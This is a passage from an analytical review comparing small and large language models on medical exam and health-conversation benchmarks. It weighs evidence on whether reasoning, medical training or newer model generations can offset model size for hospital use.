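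The cap would produce the same pattern, since longer reasoning is more likely to hit the limit. DeepSeek released R1 in seven sizes. If the 99.2% figure is a plain average over all seven and every failure came from the full model, about 5.6% of that model's answers would have failed, which is close to the size of the gap. This is the extreme case, so the cap probably explains only part of the difference.

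Other studies have found higher scores for the full R1 on Chinese licensing exams. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review of published studies, cites 92%, and Wang and colleagues measured 96.0% on the 2021 exam, while the best scores Bi and colleagues report on the national exams are a little over 89%. Different years and prompts could explain the gap, but so could test conditions in Bi and colleagues' study that lowered the full R1's score. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a 70B model reasons better than a 671B model.

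The 70B model also showed little sign of its advantage on work closer to a hospital's own. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, it answered 94.8% of questions about patient records correctly, while the general models Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.3% and 94.9%. The 7B model distilled from R1 scored 50.4%, below general models of similar size. Finding a fact in a record takes little inference, so reasoning training had little to add.

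### OpenAI's open models on HealthBench

HealthBench avoids the limits of multiple-choice exams by grading free-form replies. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations, with points for what a good reply should contain and penalties for errors. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a list gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about current medicines and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for a harmful dose. A reply that advises emergency care in plain language but recommends the harmful dose scores (10 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 30%.

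HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were difficult even for the leading models. HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. OpenAI published these scores, in percent, for its two open models at their high reasoning level and for some of its closed models.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
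| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.6 | 30.0 | 89.9 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |

Those who think reasoning can replace size can point to the 20B model's lead of more than ten points over GPT-4o, a general model. The 20B model also scored slightly higher than o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI does not publish o1's size but describes the 20B model as significantly smaller. By this measure, a hospital could run the 20B model on a single ordinary workstation and get better health answers than from the best closed model of a year or so earlier.

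Those who think size still decides performance can point to the 120B model, which the same company released on the same day with similar reasoning training. It leads the 20B model by 15 points overall and scores almost three times as high on the hard conversations. The 20B model also scores lower than every other model, including GPT-4o, in the Consensus column. The Consensus criteria cover basic points of good practice, and a hospital might reasonably care more about them than about the overall average.

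Moving from low to high reasoning raised the 20B model's HealthBench score by 2.1 points and the 120B model's by 4.6, so the gap between the two open models widened. On HealthBench Consensus, the 20B model's score fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. On competition mathematics, it rose from 42.1% to 92.1%, within four points of the larger model. Longer reasoning let the small model nearly catch up where the problem contains what is needed to solve it, but not in health conversations.

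### HealthBench scores since then

Comparisons between HealthBench scores from different reports can mislead, because the choice of judge model has a large effect. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes regrading GPT-OSS 120B with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge. The model scored 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard than OpenAI had reported for the same reasoning level, and 27.4 points higher with a Qwen3 model as judge. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reported 34.7 on Hard for a 32B medical model, against 30.0 for GPT-OSS 120B and 46.2 for GPT-5. A change of judge can produce a difference much larger than the 4.7 points between the 32B model and GPT-OSS 120B.

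The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, is a better basis for comparison because NAVER graded many models with the same judge and ran most of them with thinking both on and off. The table gives scores on HealthBench Hard and the expert-level exam questions of MedXpertQA.

| Model | Parameters | MedXpertQA, thinking off | MedXpertQA, thinking on | Hard, thinking off | Hard, thinking on |
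|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 34.0 | 44.0 | 26.7 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 53.9 | 58.6 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| KMed-31B | 31B | 56.3 | 58.6 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B | 35.9 | 51.1 | 27.5 | 29.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 30.0 | 51.4 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | 52.6 | 59.5 | 38.6 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 60.5 | 62.3 | 38.3 | 42.3 |

Whether a smaller model beats a larger one can depend on which of them reasons. On MedXpertQA, Qwen3.8 27B with thinking on beats the 753B GLM-5.2 with thinking off by 14 points, but when both think, GLM-5.2 leads by seven. On MedQA-USMLE, the 27B model similarly goes from a lead of almost ten points to a deficit of one. GLM-5.2 gained more than twice as much from thinking on MedXpertQA as the 27B model did. Bi and colleagues' comparison with large general models leaves out gains of this kind.

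Gemma 4 31B is better evidence that a small model can match a large one. It beats both of the larger open models on MedXpertQA with thinking on or off, so reasoning can't be the main reason for its lead. Differences in training data are a more likely explanation.

KMed-31B scored higher on Hard than any other model NAVER tested, including closed models, though NAVER didn't test the newest closed ones. NAVER built it from Gemma 4 31B, which scored less than half as much with thinking on. Turning thinking on had raised Gemma's score by less than a point, so most of the improvement came from medical training. NAVER trained separate models for exam questions, diagnosis and consultations, then combined them into one. It trained the consultation model on simulated conversations in which the user leaves out relevant details, and rewarded it for meeting lists of criteria much like HealthBench's.

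The gains were largest in the areas this training targeted. With thinking off, the score for using the user's context rose from 9.0 to 36.2, and the score for completeness rose from 21.4 to 45.8. Accuracy rose much less, from 34.9 to 44.0. A small model can evidently learn to ask for missing information and to cover more of what a physician would want to see. These skills are useful in a consultation, but they differ from the multi-step inference that Bi and colleagues base their case on.

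Length also inflates these scores, because a longer reply tends to meet more criteria. When NAVER trained the consultation specialist with a separate reward for each criterion, its answers were about twice as long as those from a version rewarded with a single overall rating. The longer answers scored higher on Hard (56.2 against 50.5), but much lower after an adjustment for length (3.8 against 31.9). NAVER chose the single rating for this reason, but acknowledges that adjusting for length still changes the ranking on Hard. KMed-31B's lead over Claude Opus 5 therefore depends partly on how much one values a longer answer.

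KMed-31B's lead also doesn't extend to the other tests. On HealthBench Professional, which uses requests that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians, it scores 59.2 and Claude Opus 5 scores 69.2. On published patient cases, it is ten to eleven points behind the closed models, about the same gap as Gemma had before the medical training. Results for other small medical models differ even more between tests. Shanzhi-M1, with 32B parameters, has a self-reported score of 44.7 on HealthBench Hard, but NAVER measured only 19.3% on MedXpertQA.

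Even smaller models have made large gains on HealthBench. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7B and 4B parameters to run on laptops and phones. The models trained on about ten million examples written by a 235B medical model, followed by reinforcement learning. On HealthBench Hard, the 4B model beat MedGemma 27B by 15.3 points and the 1.7B model beat it by 11.7. On seven sets of exam questions, the 4B model only matched MedGemma 27B.

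MedGemma 27B is now easy to beat. It answers without long reasoning, and in NAVER's tests it scored 21.8 on Hard, well below newer models of its size. The result for a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 is more telling. It scored 7.0 on HealthBench before Vitabile and colleagues gave it medical training and 58.0 afterward, so reasoning training alone had done almost nothing for its health answers. The MedPsy models also learned from the 235B teacher, so their results depend partly on a large model.

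Large models benefit from medical training as well. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes training Kimi-K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, to stop leaving out points that physicians expect. The model's score rose from 22.2 to 36.8 on Hard and from 50.3 to 66.2 on Professional. Its gain on Hard is smaller than KMed-31B's and its Professional score is higher, but the two reports used different judges. NAVER notes that Cura's developers used feedback from HealthBench to guide training, which may have raised the model's scores.

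Small models without such training still score well below frontier models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compares 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, using three judges. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored about 45%, level with Google's and Anthropic's lighter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The five best models scored between 61% and 63%.

Models with similar general ability can perform differently on medical tests, as Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.2 do. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on a broad index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point below GLM-5.2. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called this result "truly astonishing" for a model of its size. In NAVER's tests with both models thinking, Qwen3.8 27B was 12 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on HealthBench Hard, but five points behind on published patient cases, six behind on specialist board questions and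 seven behind on MedXpertQA.

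## The view that size still decides

People who think size still decides accuracy point out that the largest models now reason too, so a small reasoning model has no advantage to offset their extra knowledge. On this view, a hospital should compare a 9B or 20B model with frontier models from the same year and expect the smaller model to be less accurate.

### Six providers, two sizes

To compare models by size, Nananukul and Kejriwal chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google). In September 2026 they gave all twelve the same prompt and the same 3,076 questions. Pairing models from one company keeps the training data and methods roughly constant, so most of the difference within a pair should come from size.

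All twelve models reasoned before choosing an answer. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba trained theirs to reason at length. The Llama and MedGemma models have no such training and wrote out a few steps when prompted to. The two models in each pair reasoned in much the same way, so a small model could not outperform the larger one just because the larger one answered without reasoning.

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of the six smaller and six larger models. MedBullets is a set of clinical cases written for US board exam preparation.

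| Test | Questions | Smaller models | Larger models | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 83.6 | 92.4 | 8.8 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 70.9 | 81.7 | 10.8 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 71.3 | 84.7 | 13.4 |
| All questions | 3,076 | 77.2 | 85.9 | 8.7 |

The larger models' lead almost disappears on PubMedQA, probably because each question includes a research abstract with most of the information needed to answer it, so knowing more facts helps little. The lead is widest on MedBullets. Every model scored lower there than on MedQA-USMLE, but the smaller models dropped 12.3 points on average and the larger ones only 7.7.

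Human experts score 87% on MedQA-USMLE. All six larger models passed that mark, but only two of the smaller ones did, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. V4 Flash is small only compared with V4 Pro, and most hospitals could not run it.

The overall lead is statistically significant (P = .02), but it rests on only six pairs. The figure is reliable for these models, since a different sample of questions would move it by less than a point. It is a much less certain estimate of how much size would add at another company, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 15 points.

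### Without the answer choices

Because clinicians do not give a model four diagnoses to choose from, Nananukul and Kejriwal repeated 2,576 of the questions without the answer options. They left out PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded the written answers. An independent licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of the grades and agreed with 49.

Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer options were removed. Some of this drop is an artifact, because certain exam questions make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA question about a child's molar asks only for "the true statement". Such questions lower every model's score, but they don't explain why the smaller models lost more. The larger models' lead grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, with an increase in all six pairs. When the options are visible, a model can rule out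 implausible ones or recognize an answer it could not have produced, and the smaller models seem to rely on this more.

How much the lead grows depends partly on how it is measured. With the options, Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 89.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 3.5 9B 83.3%, a gap of 6.3 points. Without them, the scores were 60.7% and 46.5%, a gap of 14.2 points. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, were 8.6 for the larger model and 5.0 for the smaller with the options, a ratio of 1.7. Without them, the odds were 1.5 and 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, so the larger model's relative advantage hardly changed. Nananukul and Kejriwal likewise found across all the pairs that the gap widens in points but not in odds, because scores near 90% leave little room for a gap in points. The gap in points is more useful to the hospital because it is the number of additional questions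 out of a hundred that the larger model would get right.

Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode when it saw the options, at about 5,700 tokens per question including the prompt. Without the options it used about 530, compared with about 1,950 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. The 9B model therefore probably answered the open questions with little reasoning, which may explain part of its 36.8-point fall. With the Alibaba pair excluded, the average lead still grows from 10.8 to 13.2 points.

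Removing the answer options lowered the scores of the two MedGemma models the most, by 40.0 points for the 4B version and 37.6 for the 27B. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model depend more on the options. But the MedGemma models also wrote the least, using only about 200 tokens per open question, and the question itself took up much of that. GPT-OSS 20B scored almost nine points below MedGemma 27B with the options but slightly above it without them (49.9% against 48.5%).

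### Could memorized questions explain the lead?

A larger model can also memorize more of the exam questions, since these are public and widely copied online. If the lead came from remembered questions, it would not carry over to new patients. To test for memorization, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's answer choices and asked it to write the question. The judge decided whether the model's question tested the same knowledge as the original.

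The strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions and the weakest on 9%. The larger models were 7.2 points ahead on average. One would expect this gap if memory produced their lead in accuracy, but also if larger models are better at guessing what four drug names have in common.

The researchers then looked at the questions that only the larger model in a pair had answered correctly. If memory explained these successes, the larger model should have been especially good at reconstructing those questions. Instead, its reconstruction rate on them was below its own average in all six pairs, by a mean of 6.5 points. This is only weak evidence against memory, because questions that a smaller model gets wrong tend to be hard, and hard questions are probably also difficult to reconstruct, whether or not the model has seen them before.

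The paper's other results give better support. On the questions that each model failed to reconstruct, the larger models led by an average of 10.1 points, the same as on the full set. The researchers also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions, named the exam, and asked for the second half word for word. Only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close to the original text. A model could still remember an answer without the wording, so memory may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to account for most of a ten-point lead.

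### The lead pair by pair

The design assumes that the two models in a pair differ mainly in size, but several pairs also differ in age, as the next table shows. Leads are in percentage points, and months are the time between the two models' releases. The last two rows show open models of known size, which Nananukul and Kejriwal added because OpenAI and Alibaba do not publish the sizes of their larger models.

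| Provider | Smaller and larger model | Months apart | Lead on MedQA-USMLE | Lead on all questions | Lead without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 23.3 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 15.9 |
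| Google | MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B | 0 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Average of the six | | | 8.8 | 8.7 | 13.4 |
| Average without Meta | | | 6.1 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| OpenAI, open models | GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Alibaba, open models | Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 35B | 1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

The Meta pair has the widest gap in every column. Llama 4 Maverick has fifty times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but it is also nine months newer and comes from a different generation of Meta's training methods. Without this pair, the average lead on MedQA-USMLE falls from 8.8 to 6.1 points.

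Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus with the open models lowers the average lead on all questions from 8.7 to 7.2 points, which is still significant. The swap creates a new mismatch, because Qwen 3.5 35B ran with reasoning off and the 9B model with it on. With reasoning off for both, the 35B model leads by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Using that figure and leaving out Meta gives five pairs of models of about the same age, with an average lead of about 5.5 points. This is probably the fairest estimate of what size adds on these questions when the answer choices are visible.

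The lead also depends on how large the smaller model already is. MedGemma 27B has about seven times as many parameters as the 4B version and leads by 6.6 points. GPT-OSS 120B has between five and six times as many as the 20B model and leads by 6.1 (on HealthBench, the two were 15 points apart). DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than V4 Flash by a similar factor but has no lead. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute this to V4 Flash being optimized for speed and not much smaller than V4 Pro, but the size claim fits poorly with the parameter counts. A more likely reason is that a 284B model already stores most of the knowledge these exams test, so extra parameters add little.

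*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) tested four general models from the same release of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B, which avoided differences in age and training recipe. The test had 189 patient cases from the Chinese licensing exam, each with two to four questions, and the models answered every question in a separate conversation. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 74.4% for the 3B model to 89.6% for the 32B model. The share of cases with every question correct rose more, from 48.1% to 76.2%.

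The second measure magnifies differences because errors add up over a case. A model that answers 74.4% of questions correctly gets all three questions in a case right about 41% of the time, while one that answers 89.6% correctly does so about 72% of the time. The researchers found that the larger models' case scores were close to what independent errors would produce, so a model doesn't need special skill with whole cases to do well on them.

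On this exam, most of the improvement came among the smaller models. The 3B model was significantly worse than each of the others, but the 14B and 32B models did not differ significantly on whole cases. DeepSeek-R1, which is about twenty times the size of the 32B general model and was trained to reason, answered 89.9% of the questions correctly, practically the same as the 32B model.

### Model generation

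The strongest evidence against the view that size decides is in Nananukul and Kejriwal's own scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B are almost the same size, but they scored 67.5% and 91.9% on MedQA-USMLE. That 24.4-point difference is larger than the gap between any smaller model and its larger counterpart. Scores on this test span 26.5 points among the six smaller models and 5.9 among the six larger ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a team that can use only models it hosts itself should worry more about which small model it picks than about missing out on a frontier model.

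Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 9B in March 2026. Over those twenty months, developers improved their training data and methods and added reasoning training. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed. This matters little for the hospital, since a newer model includes all the improvements, but it matters a lot for the wider argument, because a gain from better data would support neither the view that reasoning replaces size nor the view that size decides.

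The best-known measurement of this progress is the estimate that ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. It comes from a group at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N

where N is the model's actual number of parameters and N̂ is its effective size, the number of parameters that a fixed series of reference models would need to reach the same score. If an 8B model scores as well as a 24B reference model would, its density is 3. To find N̂, the group trained small reference models at several sizes, fitted a curve from size to prediction error and a second one from prediction error to test score, and then read the two curves backwards from the score of the model in question.

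They applied this to 29 open base models, using five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density at any given time doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4B model released in February 2024, matched the 7B Mistral model released about four months earlier. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

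None of the five tests is medical, and the trend follows the best model of each period, so an average new model will fall short of it. ModelBest also helps develop MiniCPM, so it has an interest in showing that small models improve quickly. But other evidence also suggests that they do. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. On GPQA's science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. An 8B model that DeepSeek trained ten months later on reasoning text from its own models scored 61%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

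Qwen 3.5 9B scored two points higher on MedQA-USMLE than Llama 4 Maverick, a 400B model eleven months older. At the Tsinghua group's rate of improvement, eleven months would make up for a ninefold difference in size, but the difference here was more than fortyfold. On MedMCQA, however, where most questions require a single fact, Maverick was 5.3 points ahead, and when the answer choices were removed, it led by almost seven points across the three tests.

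Li's explanation is that skills such as reasoning and following instructions can be packed into fewer parameters over time, but arbitrary facts cannot. On the same obscure facts used to compare model sizes, newer models of a given size did no better than older ones. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If recall had improved as fast as the Tsinghua estimate implies, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Making a model ten times larger added 15.9 points, while turning thinking on added about two.

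Part of this flat trend could come from newer models refusing to answer more often. Li counts a refusal as an error, and some developers have trained their newer models to refuse when unsure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than its predecessor, mostly because it declined to answer far more often. Anthropic's models are not among the 100, but a similar change in open models would hide some real progress. The change would have to be large to explain most of the tenfold gap between the measured and predicted rates.

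If Li is right, the generation effect helps the hospital most with common conditions, where the facts are well documented and the hard part is applying them. For these, a newer 9B model may be as good as a large model from a year or two earlier. For rare diseases and seldom-used drugs, the hospital would gain much less by waiting for the next small model.

### Radiology reports and pediatric intensive care

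Tests closer to clinical work can show a much larger effect of size. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI report findings* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, from 8B to 671B parameters, on 4,293 reports from three Chinese hospitals. Each model received a short clinical history and the radiologist's description of the scan, rewritten in a standard structure, and had to name the diagnoses. The answer for a patient counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference list of diagnoses.

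The two models below 10B got about 30% of patients right, and accuracy generally rose with size, up to 87.1% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had expected even relatively small models to do well, and they attribute the failure to a lack of specialist knowledge and of the ability to interpret complex findings. Medical training did not make up for smaller size. MedGemma 27B and the 14B Baichuan-M1 did about as well as the general model Qwen2.5 32B, and all three were well behind R1.

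This 57-point gap overstates the effect of size. The reports contain 2.3 diagnoses on average, and one error makes the whole patient count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model would need to get only about 60% of single diagnoses right to reach 30% of patients, and about 94% to reach 87%. The two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and a 9B model based on Google's Gemma 2, are also older general models, while R1 is a reasoning model. The reports were in Chinese, which may also have lowered Llama's score. Nobody has shown how a recent 9B reasoning model would do on these reports, but judging by exam results, it would probably do much better than 30%.

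The input text also mattered. R1 got 72.0% of patients right from the hospitals' original free text, 15 points fewer than from the structured version with the clinical history. Given that structured version, Llama 3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B performed about as well as R1 did on the free text. A hospital could therefore make up for some of the difference in size by preparing its data better. However, DeepSeek-V3, which rewrote the reports, has 671B parameters itself. The rankings stayed the same when the team rewrote the reports with another large model, Kimi-K2, but they did not try a small one.

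In pediatric intensive care, the benefit of size levelled off much sooner. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models in Answering Pediatric Critical Care*, Chanci, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested eight general models from 2B to 70B parameters on 92 multiple-choice questions. They prompted the models either to give a short explanation with the answer or to reason through each option in turn. These are the percentages of correct answers.

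| Model | Parameters | Short explanation | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6B | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 3.8B | 67.4 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2B | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Phi-4 | 14.7B | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.4B | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6B | 73.9 | 78.3 |

With short explanations, accuracy rose by 26 points between 2.6B and 8B but by only four more between 8B and 70B. The largest model was about as accurate as two doctors in specialist training, who scored 73.9% and 81.5%. Phi-4, Microsoft's general model without the reasoning training of Phi-4 Reasoning, did nearly as well as the 70B model with a fifth of the parameters. Chanci and colleagues attribute its performance to its training data and design. The study had only 92 questions, so the 95% interval around each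 score is about nine points either way, and the study was too small to detect a moderate difference between Phi-4 and the 70B model.

The last column also supports the view that size matters. Step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of four of the five models below 10B and raised the scores of all three larger models. No single model's change was statistically significant, but the pattern fits earlier findings, which the researchers cite, that a model must reach a certain size before such prompts help it. A very small model may make more mistakes when it writes more. These models had no reasoning training, however, and m1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 show that such training can raise the scores of 7B and 8B models. The result therefore suggests a limit on what a hospital can achieve by changing the prompt, but it is weaker evidence about what a developer can achieve by training.

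Ren and colleagues also found a clear gap on MR-Bench, a test they built from real clinical records. The best model below 10B, Qwen3 8B, averaged 43.6%, while frontier models reached about 60%. Ren and colleagues describe scale and extensive pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, as the dominant factors in complex medical reasoning. Three of the five frontier models ran in thinking mode, so size may not account for the whole difference. The gap is much smaller than the one in the MRI study.

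A smaller model trained for one specific task can outperform a much larger one. *From zero-shot to fine-tuning* compares models that look for errors in ultrasound reports. Qwen3 14B, trained on this task, reached a macro-F1 of 0.739, against 0.547 for the 671B DeepSeek-V3. Macro-F1 combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives every error type equal weight. DeepSeek-V3 had only a few worked examples in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have scored after the same training. But a hospital that can't host a 671B model can't train one either, and for a narrow task like this one, training a 14B model on its own reports may be the better option.

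## The view that the exchange has limits

Some researchers think a small model can partly make up for its size by reasoning more, but only up to a point, which comes sooner on some tasks than on others. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula ran the fullest test of this idea, using five Google models on their own hardware. Three were the general models Gemma-3 1B, 4B and 27B. The other two, MedGemma 4B and 27B, are medical versions of the 4B and 27B models, so comparing each with the Gemma model of the same size shows what medical training adds. None of the five is a reasoning model, so the experiments test what a hospital can gain from prompting alone.

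The models answered each question in four ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, by a vote among five step-by-step attempts, and under a forced budget, which set a minimum reasoning length ranging from 128 to 1,024 tokens. If the model's reasoning was too short, a program sent back the question and everything written so far, with instructions to verify the logic and look for missed diagnoses. This repeated until the total reached the minimum.

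### Questions without supporting text

MIRAGE contains 7,663 medical questions, more than half of them from MedMCQA. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.2 points.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Vote of five | Forced, 128 | Forced, 512 | Forced, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
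| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 49.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 58.1 | 75.1 | 80.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the 1B model's score by almost seven points and Gemma-3 4B's by almost four, but raised both 27B models' scores. Forced reasoning helped every model. It lifted MedGemma 27B from 58.1% at the smallest budget to 80.1% at the largest, 20 points above its direct-answer score. The 1B model gained almost 12 points and passed Gemma-3 4B's direct-answer score, but the 4B models levelled off at around 50%. No setting brought a 1B or 4B model to the 55.3% that Gemma-3 27B reached without reasoning.

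Reasoning also widened the gap between model sizes. MedGemma 27B led the 4B version by 12.7 points when both answered directly, and by 29.5 points when each used its best setting. The larger m1 model also gained more than the smaller one from the same reasoning training.

Medical training and reasoning seemed to reinforce each other at 27B, where MedGemma's lead over Gemma-3 grew from 4.6 points with direct answers to 15.7 with voting. In NAVER's 31B model, which was trained in separate thinking and non-thinking versions, the effect depended on the test. On four multiple-choice tests, medical training changed the thinking version's scores by less than 0.3 points but raised the non-thinking version's by up to 2.5, which reduced the advantage of thinking. On HealthBench Hard, medical training made that advantage much larger.

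The results for the small models are less certain than they look. The step-by-step prompt and the 128-token budget should be almost the same test, because the opening prompt is identical and the models usually write 100 to 200 tokens in reply. Yet the 1B model scored 27.7% in one and 37.1% in the other. Unreadable answers made up at most 2% of the total, too few to explain the gap. Something other than the amount of reasoning must have affected the scores, and the harm from step-by-step prompting may be smaller than the table suggests.

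Second, Nananukul and Kejriwal got much higher scores from the same MedGemma models. In their step-by-step test, MedGemma 4B answered 85.5% of MedQA-USMLE and 73.0% of MedMCQA correctly. Those two sets make up 71% of MIRAGE, so at those rates the model would score 54% even if it got every other question wrong. Its best MIRAGE score in Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's tests was 50.6%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's runs, it used about 1,800 tokens per question, including the prompt, and wrote its reasoning in one piece. A small model may do better that way than when a program repeatedly tells it to reconsider. MedGemma 27B still led by 6.6 points in those runs, so size still helped, but the 50% ceiling for 4B models is probably partly due to the method.

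Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also tested the models on 655 questions from Israel's 2022 board exams for resident physicians, which are less likely than American exam questions to have appeared in training data. With a 512-token budget, Gemma-3 4B scored 52.5%, which beat both 27B models answering directly (48.1%) and came close to Gemma-3 27B's best score of 53.9%. MedGemma 27B was still ahead at 60.3%. No model reached the pass mark of 65%, and the median physician scored between 70% and 80%, depending on the specialty. MedGemma 4B scored 43.2%, nine points below Gemma-3 4B, the general model it came from. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suspect that medical training had narrowed it toward confident, formulaic answers, which further reasoning then reinforced, but they did not test this.

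From these results they estimate that reasoning can make up for a four- to sevenfold difference in size. The lower figure comes from the 1B model, which could match the 4B model, and the upper one from the 4B model, which could not match the 27B model on MIRAGE. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for the limit, and the 1B model's best MIRAGE score (46.2%) was still below Gemma-3 4B's whenever the 4B model had a forced budget of 256 tokens or more. Still, the estimate is close to the five- to tenfold figure that Bi and colleagues found when they compared whole families of models.

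### When the prompt contains the evidence

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula asked models 1,000 PubMedQA questions with and without the research abstract. Without it, most scores were below 45%, and several were below the 33% expected from random guessing among yes, no and maybe, so these scores are weak evidence about the models. With the abstract, the models did not have to remember the facts, and the small ones caught up with the larger ones. Each score in the table has an interval of ±2.9 points.

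| Model | Direct | Step by step | Vote of five | Forced, 128 | Forced, 256 | Forced, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 58.5 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 60.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 65.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.1 | 56.2 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 60.0 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.7 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 70.1 |

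Gemma-3 4B with a 128-token budget scored 76.0%, against 74.7% for MedGemma 27B answering directly and 77.4% for MedGemma 27B at its best. It also beat the best score of Gemma-3 27B. A hospital might therefore be able to replace a 27B model with a 4B model and a search tool that finds the right document. But the researchers always supplied the exact abstract each question was based on. A real search tool will sometimes return the wrong document, and they did not test how well the small models perform when that happens.

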